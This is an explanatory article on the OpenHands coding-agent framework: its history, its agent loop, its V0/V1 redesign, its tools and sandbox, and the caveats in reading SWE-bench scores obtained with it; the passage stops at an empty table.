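# OpenHands, an open-source framework for software-development agents, and its use as an evaluation baseline

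## What coding-agent frameworks do and where OpenHands came from

OpenHands is open-source software that lets a large language model work as a programmer. The model can run commands, edit files, browse the web and decide when its task is complete. Volunteers started the project in March 2024 under the name OpenDevin, and a company now also called OpenHands leads its development. Many people use it to get code written. Researchers also use it to compare language models by running each one inside it, and as a baseline to test whether their own specialised agents perform better.

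### From a bug report to a fix

In an ordinary bug report, a user of a Python plotting library might write that saving a chart crashes whenever the legend sits outside the frame, and paste in the error message. A maintainer will search the code for the function in the message, reproduce the crash, trace it to perhaps a dozen lines in two files, change them, and run the project's tests to check whether anything else broke. Writing the change is a small part of this work. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it can suggest a change, but somebody else has to find the relevant code, make the change and check whether the crash is gone.

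Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, tested how well models could resolve real reports of this kind from text alone. The average report was 195 words long. The average codebase, excluding tests, had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed an average of 33 lines. No model of the time could take that much text as input, so a keyword search chose which files to include. When the input was limited to 27,000 tokens (word fragments), the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half the cases. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

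Poor search explains only part of this. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, it still resolved only 4.8%, and cutting those files down to the lines around the edit raised this to 5.9%. In the keyword-search runs, only 43% of its patches (files listing the lines to change) could be applied to the code. Claude 2 had no way to try a patch and correct it if it failed, as a programmer would. Models have improved enormously since 2023 and can read far longer inputs, but longer inputs don't give them a way to run the tests.

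An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly on an environment to finish a task. The model outputs a command, such as a search for a function name. The software runs the command and puts the result into the model's next input, and the model then outputs another command. The *harness* is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the loop, the handling of a history that grows too long, and the rules for stopping. Many papers call this a scaffold.

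A *framework* is software for building and running agents. OpenHands is a framework, but people also use its name for a harness, so the two are easy to confuse. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced it to researchers, listed more than ten agents that users could pick from, including one that specialised in browsing the web. The default was CodeActAgent, a generalist that acts by writing and executing code. A score reported for "OpenHands" is usually for the default agent of whatever version the researchers installed, which is one of many harnesses the framework can produce.

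A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *baseline* is a known system that researchers run on the same tasks for comparison. A score of 40% on an unfamiliar benchmark could mean a strong agent or easy tasks, and a familiar agent's score on those tasks helps to tell which. Early on, Wang and colleagues offered OpenHands's bundled agents both for people to use and to "act as baselines for different agent tasks".

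### SWE-bench and its subsets

SWE-bench, built by Jimenez and colleagues, is the benchmark mentioned most often in connection with OpenHands. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, that changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch without seeing the tests that will be used to judge it. These include at least one test that failed because of the original bug, plus older tests (a median of 51 per task) that check that what already worked still does. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the resolve rate is the percentage of tasks resolved.

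Wang and colleagues estimated that one pass of OpenHands over the full SWE-bench set would cost $6,900, at $3 a task, and mostly tested on SWE-bench Lite instead. Jimenez and colleagues created Lite to reduce this cost, selecting 300 more self-contained tasks with a focus on functional bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, addresses a different problem. Some of the original issues were too vague to act on, and some tests required details that nobody could have inferred from the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, professional developers screened the tasks for both faults, and the 500 are ones they found sound.

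A percentage on one of these sets cannot be compared directly with a percentage on another. In tests by Jimenez and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo used the same keyword search on both sets, but its score roughly doubled from 1.31% on the full set to 2.67% on Lite because the tasks were different. A "SWE-bench score" in a press release or an abstract is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which set it refers to.

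### Pipelines, loops and products

The systems that attempt these tasks differ considerably in how much they leave to the model. Agentless, from 2024, is a fixed pipeline that locates the suspicious code, generates candidate patches, tests them and chooses one. The model fills in each stage but doesn't choose what comes next. mini-SWE-agent is a minimal loop that passes the model's shell commands to a computer, returns the output, and does very little else. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, is a full product with an interface, permissions and integrations for working programmers. Anthropic develops it alongside its own models.

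OpenHands runs a loop in which the model picks every action, as mini-SWE-agent does, but the framework around that loop offers much more. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a log of every action and its result, a library of ready-made tools for editing and searching code, and a way for one agent to hand a subtask to another. The same study describes SWE-agent, an earlier system from Princeton University, as a single agent with an interface tailored to software engineering.

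The part of OpenHands that a benchmark tests can be quite small. In *Introducing the OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, Neubig builds an agent in a few lines of code with three tools (a command line, a file editor and a task list) and describes it as "essentially the same" as the agents the project uses to score near the top of SWE-bench Verified. Much of what a paying customer sees, such as the web interface, does not affect such scores.

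The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified mixes all these types of system. SWE-bench's maintainers say entries range from simple loops to systems that retrieve code and paste it in, and systems that make several attempts and review them. A high rank may therefore reflect a good model, a clever harness, or many attempts at each task. To compare language models directly, the maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" track. Researchers who run several models inside OpenHands do so for the same purpose, keeping the software fixed while changing the model.

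### From OpenDevin to OpenHands

In early 2024 the start-up Cognition AI published a demonstration of Devin, a closed-source system it presented as the first AI software engineer. According to *One Year of OpenHands* (Neubig, 2025), the open-source response began on 12 March 2024, when Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, from the team behind the Qwen language models, created a project named OpenDevin in homage.

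The OpenHands repository was almost empty at first. Hevesi (2024), in *OpenHands*, an oral history on the project's blog, quotes Robert Brennan, an engineer who found the repository by searching the web for "is Devin open source?" and saw only a paragraph promising to build an open version. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed how many people had already bookmarked the project. He proposed using Claude that same night to produce an interface that looked like Devin's, so that volunteers would have something to fill in.

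Xingyao Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, contributed research on agents that act by writing code, which became the basis of CodeActAgent. Wang's reasons for contributing are relevant to the later use of OpenHands as a baseline. Wang told Hevesi that research code nobody else uses falls behind the state of the art within about six months, and that a shared project spreads the upkeep over everyone who depends on it. Wang was also sceptical of impressive results whose code outsiders cannot run.

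Brennan, Wang and Neubig founded a company, All Hands AI, and Neubig announced it in July 2024 in *Introducing All Hands AI* (Neubig, 2024). Hui and Lin stayed in their existing careers. The project changed its name to OpenHands around this time. The press release for the company's first funding, All Hands AI's *All Hands Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development*, already used the name "OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin)". OpenHands' *In the news* dates that round to September 2024 and a further $18.8 million to November 2025, by which time the company was also called OpenHands.

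The project released its code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell it. One directory in the distributed package, containing features for enterprise customers, has a separate licence. The open code is useful for research because anyone can look up the prompts and the loop behind a published score, provided the authors state which version they ran.

The OpenHands paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning venue. By then 188 people had contributed code, and Wang and colleagues had connected the framework to 15 benchmarks in programming, web browsing and general question answering. They conceded that their agents might not come first in every category, but argued that CodeActAgent did respectably in all three areas with the same system prompt, while most of its rivals specialized in one. That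 breadth is much of the reason to use it as a baseline, because a general-purpose agent shows roughly what a model can do on a new kind of task before anyone builds specialized tools for it.

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that developed as the project grew. The agent, the evaluation code and the applications all lived in one repository. Academic groups had contributed many benchmarks, whose software requirements conflicted with one another and ended up in the product. There were more than 140 settings, and each way of starting the program changed them differently, so two runs with identical parameters "could still diverge subtly". This is a problem for a tool used to measure models, though the paper doesn't estimate how much it affected any benchmark score. The developers named the old architecture V0 and rebuilt the agent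 as a separate library, the Software Agent SDK, which is the basis of the new version, V1. Comparing an OpenHands score from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore means comparing two different programs as well as two different models.

As of December 2026 the documentation from OpenHands describes four products:

- Agent Canvas, an open-source workspace in the browser, which starts its backend on the user's own machine unless told otherwise.
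- OpenHands Cloud, a free hosted version for a single user, with a limit on the number of conversations.
- OpenHands Enterprise, which organisations run on their own infrastructure, with user roles, single sign-on and spending budgets.
- The Software Agent SDK, which runs the agents in the other three.

The command-line tool, which is probably what many programmers and some evaluation scripts used under the name OpenHands, is no longer on this list. OpenHands' *Quick Start* carries a notice that it "is no longer actively maintained". In October 2026 another OpenHands documentation page still described it as "feature-complete and primarily maintained for stability", but the current front page repeats the wording of the notice. The older browser interface is also deprecated, and the V0-era backend survives only in an archive. The replacement, Agent Canvas, was still in beta that October, according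 to Brethof AI's *OpenHands Agent Canvas review*. The project as a whole is still active, with about 85,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) on its main repository in August 2026.

Agent Canvas, one of the new products, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of the project's own agent, according to OpenHands's documentation. This makes the name "OpenHands" even more ambiguous, because someone can now work in the product without using the OpenHands harness. A published result needs to name the agent and the SDK version, since the product name no longer identifies either.

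### The question behind a score

The OpenHands SDK documentation describes the software as "becoming the preferred harness for evaluating LLMs on coding tasks". This is the company's claim about its own product, but many papers do report results as "OpenHands with model X: Y%", and readers tend to take Y as a measure of the model.

The scores that Wang and colleagues collected in 2024 cast doubt on this reading. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o resolved 22.0% with CodeActAgent and 27.3% with Agentless, a difference of about 16 tasks, though the two runs may have used different releases of GPT-4o. CodeActAgent resolved 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 7% with the much smaller GPT-4o mini. On these figures, changing the harness around GPT-4o made about as much difference as replacing GPT-4o with Claude.

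Scores can also depend on whether a model has trained on the benchmark's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce either the human fix or specific wording from the problem statement for some tasks, so part of the benchmark was in each model's training data. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect that exposure. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also notes that it significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026, so a model's score might change even if the model doesn't. A score for OpenHands with a given model therefore doesn't show by itself how much of the result is due to the model, OpenHands, the tasks, or the conditions of that run.

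## The interaction loop

Every model that runs inside OpenHands uses the same loop, issuing commands and receiving their results. The loop contains no programming knowledge, so the model makes nearly every decision about how to fix a bug.

### One cycle

In the original OpenHands paper, Wang and colleagues define an agent mainly by one function, `step`, which takes the current state of the task and returns the next action. The sketch below condenses their example and adds the loop that calls `step`.

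```
step(state):
    messages = [system prompt]
    for each event in state.history:
        add the event to messages
    reply  = model(messages)
    action = parse(reply)
    return action

run(task):
    state.history = [task]
    repeat:
        action = step(state)
        if action is "finish": stop
        observation = execute(action)
        add action and observation to state.history
```

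Someone who creates a new agent for the framework writes only `step`, and OpenHands supplies the rest.

In each cycle, the harness first turns the history into messages. The system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) comes first, followed by the task and then each past action and observation in order. The model generates a reply from these messages. `parse` sorts the reply into one of five kinds of action: a shell command, Python code, a browser command, a plain message to the user, or the finish action that ends the run. `execute` runs any command in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the user's machine, and captures the output as the observation.

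In the paper's example, a reply becomes a plain message if it matches none of the other kinds. If a model chooses the right command but formats it badly, the reply is therefore treated as a message and nothing runs. The current version expects tool calls in JSON, a structured text format, and checks each call against a template before running it. For models that can't produce such calls natively, according to Wang and colleagues' paper on the Software Agent SDK, the software describes the tools in the prompt and extracts the calls from the reply by pattern matching. Two models tested in the same harness may therefore have their replies parsed by different code.

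Take the plotting bug from earlier, where saving a chart crashes if the legend sits outside the frame. A run might go like this:

1. The history contains only the system prompt and the bug report. The model requests a search for the function named in the error message, and the observation lists two files.
2. The model requests the forty lines around the first match. The observation shows code that looks up the legend's position inside the frame and has no branch for a legend outside it.
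3. The model writes a six-line script that saves such a chart, and runs it. The observation is the same error message that the user reported.
4. The model replaces three lines in the file. The observation confirms the edit and shows the new text.
5. The model runs the script again, along with the project's tests. Everything passes.

The model issues the finish action on the next call, and the run ends. The input to that call contains the bug report, five actions and five observations, because the model retains nothing between calls and the software has to resend everything. The crash in step 3 did not interrupt the loop, because a failed command produces an observation like any other. That observation was probably the most useful one of the run.

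The loop does not require step 3. A model could edit the file right after reading it and finish without running anything, and the software would end the run in the same way. A prompt can recommend reproducing the bug first, but whether that happens depends on the model.

### The event stream and the state

Wang and colleagues call the chronological record of actions and observations the *event stream*. It includes the user's original task and any later feedback. The *state* contains the event stream, along with the running cost of the model calls, data for tracking delegation to other agents, and various execution settings. The software uses the additional data to manage a run, but `step` in the example builds the model's input from the event stream alone.

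In V1, the redesigned version, every entry in the log has a type that determines whether the model receives it. The *Events* page of the project's documentation lists the types. The model receives messages, tool calls, tool results and the system prompt. It does not receive records of the user pausing the run or the internal records of the condenser, the component that replaces old history with a summary.

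The model's input also labels each message with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and these labels can mislead later readers of the record. The condenser's summary has the "user" role, although no user wrote it. The framework can also give its own instructions that role so that the model treats them as coming from the user. The log records the true origin in a separate field. Researchers counting how often a person intervened need to use that field, because the role labels would give too high a count.

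When a tool call fails, the software returns the error to the model, which can try something else. These errors are an ordinary part of the work, and a good model will recover from them. If the runtime itself breaks down, the model receives nothing and the run ends in an error state. This has little to do with the model's ability, but a benchmark that counts every run without a working patch as a failure will lower the model's score for it too.

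Counting steps is also less simple than the pseudocode suggests. A model can request several tool calls in one reply, which the log records as separate actions and then merges into one message when it sends them back. A run can therefore contain more actions than model calls. The reverse also happens. According to OpenHands' *Agent*, another documentation page, `step()` in V1 works through a fixed order:

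- It executes any actions that were waiting for the user's approval, and returns if there were some.
- It lets the condenser shorten the history if necessary, and returns if a new summary was made.
- It queries the model and parses the reply.
- It checks whether the requested actions need approval, and returns if they do.
- It executes them and records the observations.

Several of these routes end before any new action runs. An action that needs approval takes two calls to `step()`, one to request it and one to execute it. A limit of 100 "iterations" could therefore allow different amounts of work, depending on what the software counts as an iteration.

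### Handing a subtask to another agent

An OpenHands agent can also pass part of its task to another agent. In V0, it did this through a special kind of action. The usual example was the generalist CodeActAgent, which had limited browsing support and could hand web tasks to the specialist BrowsingAgent.

Wang and colleagues tested delegation on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BrowsingAgent succeeded on 15.5% of tasks when it received them directly and on 15.3% when CodeActAgent delegated them. The gap was similar with GPT-4o (14.8% and 14.5%) and GPT-4o mini (8.5% and 8.3%). Each gap amounts to roughly two tasks, so delegation made little difference. CodeActAgent, a generalist, had little to add because the tasks only involved browsing. A task that needed both browsing and programming would have been a better test of whether delegation helps.

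The 15.3% is also the web figure behind the paper's case for CodeActAgent as a generalist, although the specialist did the browsing.

V1 turned delegation into an ordinary tool. OpenHands' *task tool set* documents the current form, in which the first agent calls the tool with a prompt and a type of sub-agent. The first agent waits while the sub-agent works through its own loop, then receives the sub-agent's final response as an observation. The software saves the sub-agent's conversation, so the first agent can resume it later with a follow-up question. Independent subtasks can run at the same time if the developer allows it.

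This keeps the first agent's history short, since an hour of work by the sub-agent adds only one action and one observation to it. But the first agent's log no longer shows everything that happened, so counting the steps in a task means adding up both logs. Wang and colleagues still describe the SDK as focused on single-agent conversations, and say that ways for several agents to collaborate need further design.

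### Why the developers rebuilt it

The redesign kept this basic cycle but changed where the software stored its settings and its record of the run, and which process ran each part.

V0's settings were the most obvious problem for research because they could make two runs with identical parameters diverge. Wang and colleagues counted 15 classes and about 2,800 lines of code behind the 140-odd fields. The command line, the web interface, the GitHub integration and the hosted service each had their own rules about which setting overrode which, so the agent did not necessarily start with the parameters that a researcher had written down.

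In V1 the agent, its tools and its connection to the model are immutable, and the software checks their settings once, when it creates them. Everything that changes during a run is in a single object, the *conversation state*, which contains an append-only event log and a few fields such as the agent's current status. When the condenser shortens the history, it adds a note listing the events to leave out of the model's input, but those events stay in the log.

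If the developer turns on saving, V1 writes each event to its own file. After a crash, the software reads the files in order, looks for an action that has no observation, and continues from there. Programmers call this event sourcing. The team decided against keeping the state in a database because it would tie the SDK to one storage system and make it harder to replay a run offline.

"Replay" here means restoring the record of a run, which lets a researcher see exactly what happened, without rerunning the commands in the log. A second run could still go differently, because a model may give a different reply to exactly the same history.

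The software now writes to disk at every step, which could slow it down. Wang and colleagues measured save and restore times on 433 conversations from SWE-bench Verified, containing 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, while a call to the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Restoring the longest conversation, which had 358 events, took 19 milliseconds, or 32 including the search for unfinished actions.

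V0 also required a sandbox for everything. The agent ran in one process and its commands ran in another, inside a Docker container. Either could crash while the other kept running. On the hosted service, one user's agent could visit so many web pages that the oversized screenshots exhausted the shared resources and crashed other people's agents. Users who wanted an agent to work directly on their own machine needed a separate implementation of the tools, which then diverged from the main one.

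V1 runs the agent and its tools in one process by default and makes the sandbox optional. A developer who wants isolation changes the workspace setting, and the whole process moves into a container. The same agent code can therefore run on a laptop or a server. However, a new user who keeps the default settings gets an agent with direct access to the machine, whereas V0 would have put a container between the two.

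The OpenHands team separated the agent from the applications that use it. In V0, the agent's code had accumulated special cases for particular interfaces and benchmarks. The SDK now contains the agent, while the command-line tool, the browser workspace and the benchmark code are in separate repositories.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) examined the source code as it stood in July 2026 and confirms much of this. It found that the main OpenHands repository contained only the application and server, and that the loop was in the SDK. The application was then at version 1.10.0 and used version 1.33.0 of the SDK, so the application's version number alone doesn't identify the harness. The paper also found a tool, on by default, that lets the model switch to a different model profile. Immutable components therefore don't guarantee that a run uses only one model, and an evaluator who wants to test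 a single model has to make sure that no other is available.

### Evidence on the redesign

Wang and colleagues present two main comparisons of V0 and V1, one of reliability and one of benchmark scores.

In a reliability comparison, both versions of the hosted service, V0 and V1, ran side by side for 15 days. OpenHands's own software caused 78.0 errors per 1,000 conversations in V0 and 30.0 in V1, excluding failures at model providers.

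Most of V0's errors came from its two-process design. Failed authentication between the parts of the system accounted for 43.0 per 1,000, and runtimes that weren't ready in time for another 18.8. V1 had no such errors because it no longer sends messages between the two parts. Nearly all of V1's errors came from its internal logic, and most of those from a single condenser bug introduced when the team added support for extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The developers have since fixed the bug, so V1's error rate should now be lower, but they give no later figure.

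This is good evidence that the new design removed a class of failures from the hosted service, but weaker evidence about benchmark runs. The paper doesn't report how users were divided between the two versions, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Also, a researcher who ran V0 on a single machine would not have had the same authentication problems that occurred on a large cluster.

The second comparison is more important for anyone who reads OpenHands scores. The team ran two Claude models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in both versions:

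| Model | V0 | V1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 72.8% | +8.2 points |

The redesigned V1 solved 41 more tasks than V0 with Sonnet 4.5, but scored the same with Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to extended thinking, which V1 supports and which would have been hard to add to V0.

Switching from V0 to V1 left Sonnet 4's score unchanged but raised Sonnet 4.5's by 8.2 points, which reversed their ranking. A researcher using V0 would have concluded that Sonnet 4 was the better programmer by 3.4 points, while one using V1 would have favored Sonnet 4.5 by 4.8. The harness would matter much less for comparisons if it affected every model equally, because the ranking would stay the same. Using V0 for both models did not make the comparison fair, because V0 could not use something that the newer model benefited from.

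A rough calculation that treats each run as an independent sample of 500 tasks gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for the difference between any two of these scores. The 8.2-point gain is nearly three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between the two models are each less than two standard errors, so the reversal in their ranking is less certain. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because all four runs used the same tasks, but the paper reports no repeated runs that could confirm this.

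The explanation is also less certain than the gain. V1 differs from V0 in many ways, and the team did not report a run of Sonnet 4.5 in V1 with extended thinking turned off, which would have isolated its effect. They also don't say whether extended thinking was on for Sonnet 4. If it was, it is unclear why it didn't help, and if it wasn't, the two models ran under different settings.

V1's developers were also testing their own product. They wanted to show that V1 preserved what V0 could do and improved on it where possible, and they found that it did. They had good reason to make V1 work well with the newest model and little reason to do the same for V0, which they were about to replace. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but they compare a current product with an outgoing one, so the 8.2 points shouldn't be read as the value of event logs and immutable components.

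### Other ways to build the loop

OpenHands's loop is one of several designs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) classifies 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions, including loop type, tools, and history handling, based on a reading of their source code. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so the study does not show which design is best.

The main types of loop differ in who decides what happens next:

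| Type of loop | Agents | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | The software, which runs ten stages in order with no feedback between them |
| User-driven | Aider | The user, who chooses the files and starts each edit; the software then asks for corrections if checks fail |
| Phased | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The software moves from phase to phase, and the model makes choices within each |
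| Sequential | OpenHands, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode | The model, one action after another |
| Tree search | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | The model proposes alternatives, and a scoring step picks which to pursue |

The sequential type is often called ReAct, after a 2023 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Rombaut considers who drives the loop to be arguably the most fundamental of the 12 dimensions. In Aider, a person has already found the relevant files, so a model isn't penalized for being poor at searching, whereas in OpenHands the model has to find them itself and its score suffers if it fails.

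The designs also handle mistakes differently. OpenHands makes a single attempt and refines it. If an edit is wrong, the model has to detect the error from the observations and repair it. DARS-Agent can return to an earlier point and try something else, but it has to reset the container and rerun every command up to that point. Moatless Tools avoids this replay by keeping its file changes in memory. By default, Agentless generates 20 candidate patches separately and picks one by majority vote. It doesn't refine them.

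In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4o did better with Agentless than with CodeActAgent, but some of that lead may have come from Agentless making many attempts at each task rather than from using a pipeline instead of a loop. For this reason, Rombaut recommends that benchmarks report single-attempt and multiple-attempt results separately.

OpenHands stood out most in how it keeps its history, as the only one of the 13 agents to use event sourcing. mini-SWE-agent keeps a plain list of messages and sends all of it to the model each time, while Aider overwrites old messages with a summary. OpenHands keeps the full history even after the condenser has shortened what the model sees, which is a clear advantage for researchers who want to study a run afterwards.

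These classifications warrant some caution. The OpenHands components that Rombaut names, such as the special action for delegation, belong to V0, although the study appeared after V1. Rombaut also did the study alone, with help from language models. Rombaut later checked 296 claims against the code and corrected 19, mostly for wrong line numbers. At least one inconsistency remains, since Rombaut writes in the methods section that OpenHands has no logic for summarising its history but describes nine versions of it in the results.

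*Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar study of eleven systems, notes that Rombaut left out Claude Code, whose source was not published, and did not cover permissions or the content of prompts. Later work supports the taxonomy's description of the loop, however. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) applied the taxonomy to Codex CLI, OpenCode and Ark, a much smaller research prototype, and found that all three use the same sequential loop, in which the model picks each tool.

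OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent differ greatly in size and complexity, but they too share this type of loop. If the same model scores differently in the two, the difference must come from chance or from something in the harness other than the loop type, such as the prompts, the tools, the handling of long histories or the stopping rules.

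## Tools, sandbox and network access

A tool is an operation the harness offers the model, such as running a shell command or replacing text in a file. mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell. OpenHands has always offered more, although its designers started with the view that a model should act mostly by writing code.

### Acting by writing code

Early agents usually had a fixed set of tools. The model named a tool and gave its arguments in JSON or another set format, and the software ran that one call. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed an alternative called CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program for each action. An interpreter runs the program, and the output or error message becomes the observation.

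CodeAct lets an agent act by writing Python instead of choosing tools from a menu. To find the warmest of ten cities using a weather tool from a menu, an agent makes ten calls and reads ten results. With CodeAct, it can write a loop that looks up every city and prints the warmest. The model can also import existing Python packages without anyone having to turn each one into a tool, and its training data contains far more Python than any particular menu format.

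Wang and colleagues compared code, JSON and text actions on 17 models. In the first test, each problem needed only one tool call, so code's loops and variables gave no advantage. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models, but GPT-4 Turbo did better with JSON (82.7% correct) than with code (76.7%), possibly because OpenAI had trained it on JSON calls. The second test had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns with code. Most of the open models solved almost none of these tasks in any format.

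GPT-4 Turbo's advantage disappeared when there were no operations to combine, so it came from combining them. These tests did not cover bug fixing in large repositories, and the models are long out of date. The distinction between JSON and code has also become less sharp. OpenHands now expects JSON calls, but a call to its terminal tool can contain any shell command, including one that runs a Python script, so a model can still write a loop and run it in a single step.

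### What the default agent can do

In addition to its shell, Python and browser actions, the first version of OpenHands by Wang and colleagues had a library of Python functions called AgentSkills. The library included functions for editing a file, scrolling through it, and reading PDFs and images. The current SDK has reorganised these abilities into separate tools:

| Ability | First version | Current SDK |
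|---|---|---|
| Run shell commands | Bash | Terminal |
| Run Python | A persistent Jupyter session | Scripts run through the terminal |
| Edit files | Functions loaded into the Python session | File editor |
| Use websites | Chromium browser | Browser tools |
| Keep a task list | Not in the core set | Task tracker |
| End the run | Finish action | Finish tool |
| Write down reasoning | Text alongside an action | Think tool, which changes nothing in the environment |

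Developers can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. They can also leave tools out, as Neubig does with the browser in the three-tool example. That agent may still have web access, because a terminal can also download pages.

### One tool call from start to finish

In the plotting example, the model wrote a script that reproduced the crash and then ran it. With the SDK's optional risk rating switched on, the call might look like this:

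```
{
  "name": "execute_bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "python reproduce.py",
    "security_risk": "MEDIUM"
  }
}
```

Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the SDK, describe what the software does with such a call:

1. It validates the arguments against the tool's template. If the command is missing or has the wrong type, nothing runs.
2. It turns a valid call into an action, and checks whether the action needs the user's approval.
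3. The tool's *executor*, the code that does the work, runs the command. If the command refers to a stored secret such as a password, the executor supplies the value at this point.
4. It packages the output as an observation and converts that into text for the model, masking any secret values.

Tools connected through MCP are handled the same way. Validation checks only the form of a call, so a valid command can still delete the wrong file or run the wrong test.

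### When a special tool is worth adding

A shell can already search, read and edit files, but Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that agents benefit from separate tools for these tasks because the shell suits people better than it suits models. People can skim past irrelevant output, but every line takes up some of a model's limited input and may distract it. Many shell commands also print nothing when they change a file, so a model may get no sign that it has broken the indentation.

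SWE-agent's agent-computer interface was a small set of simple commands with short, informative replies. A search returned at most 50 results, with a prompt to narrow the query if there were more. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the new text, but rejected changes that introduced serious syntax errors.

When both prompts included a worked demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with this interface and 11.0% with a plain shell, a gap of 7.0 points. The gap was 9.0 points when neither prompt included one. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with the demonstration to a shell agent without it.

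Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time. It resolved 10.3% of tasks without the edit command, and 15.0% with the edit command but no syntax check. Removing the special search commands gave 15.7%. Replacing them with a search that displayed one match at a time gave 12.0%, worse than no search tool, because the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or input space. The difference between 12.0% and 15.7% is only 11 tasks and could be chance. Removing the edit command reduced the number of resolved tasks by 23, which is harder to attribute to chance.

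OpenHands borrowed SWE-agent's editing functions but restricted what else could be added, because someone has to write and maintain every tool. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues limited new skills to those that did something a model could not readily do by writing code itself, or that called another model, for example to transcribe speech. Editing a few lines in the middle of a file qualified, but reading a spreadsheet file did not, because models could already do that with a Python package.

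This rule seems sensible, but its result depends on the model. An editing tool that GPT-4 Turbo badly needed in 2024 may add little for a model that can write a reliable editing script.

### The sandbox

Each V0 session had its own Docker container, with separate files and processes. A small server inside the container received each action, passed it to the shell, the Python session or the browser, and returned the result. The software mounted the user's project folder in the container, so the agent's edits to that folder changed the user's own files. Deleting files anywhere else would have affected only the container.

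Containers are useful for benchmarks even when safety isn't a concern. An old bug may appear only with the Python version and libraries of its time, and a fix may fail for unrelated reasons with newer ones. OpenHands can install its server in any Docker image (a saved environment), so each task can have the environment it needs. Using a fresh container for each attempt also prevents files left over from one attempt from affecting the next.

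The sandbox is optional in V1, so a researcher has to remember to turn it on. Even then, the agent may have internet access, because Docker containers normally do.

### Risk ratings when nobody is present

V1 can also stop a dangerous command before it runs. A *security analyzer* rates each action, and a *confirmation policy* decides whether to wait for a person's approval. OpenHands' *Security* page defines four ratings:

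- LOW covers reading and searching.
- MEDIUM covers changes such as editing files.
- HIGH covers dangerous operations such as deleting files or gaining administrator rights.
- UNKNOWN covers anything the analyzer did not or could not rate.

The standard analyzer has the model rate the risk of its own actions. It adds a required `security_risk` field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in when calling the tool. This needs no extra model call, but someone who manipulates the model into running a harmful command could presumably manipulate the rating too. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* guide therefore also describes analyzers that look for fixed patterns, such as a download piped straight into a shell. A developer can combine several analyzers, in which case the highest rating applies.

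By default, the ConfirmRisky policy requires approval for actions rated HIGH or UNKNOWN. If nobody responds, the agent waits, and a benchmark run could sit idle until its time limit. The project's example script instead rejects the action if it receives no input, and the model can then try something else. Under a third policy, NeverConfirm, the agent runs every action without approval. The documentation recommends this policy for fully autonomous agents.

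With ConfirmRisky on, an evaluation would partly measure how models label the risk of their own commands. The documentation's example of a HIGH action is deleting a temporary cache folder, which is usually harmless. A model that labelled this HIGH would stop for confirmation, while one that labelled it MEDIUM would carry on and perhaps fix the bug. Using NeverConfirm in a disposable container avoids this problem, but without a container the policy lets the model run commands on the researcher's own machine without confirmation.

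### Whether more tools raise scores

SWE-agent's results suggested that well-designed tools help, but those results came from early-2024 models. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this holds for newer models, and the results depend heavily on the model.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* so that they could change one component while keeping the loop fixed. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared two tool sets, both of which included a shell and helper tools for planning and memory. The full set also had seven tools for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files and for fetching web pages.

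| Model | SWE-bench Verified: full set | SWE-bench Verified: shell only | Terminal-Bench: full set | Terminal-Bench: shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
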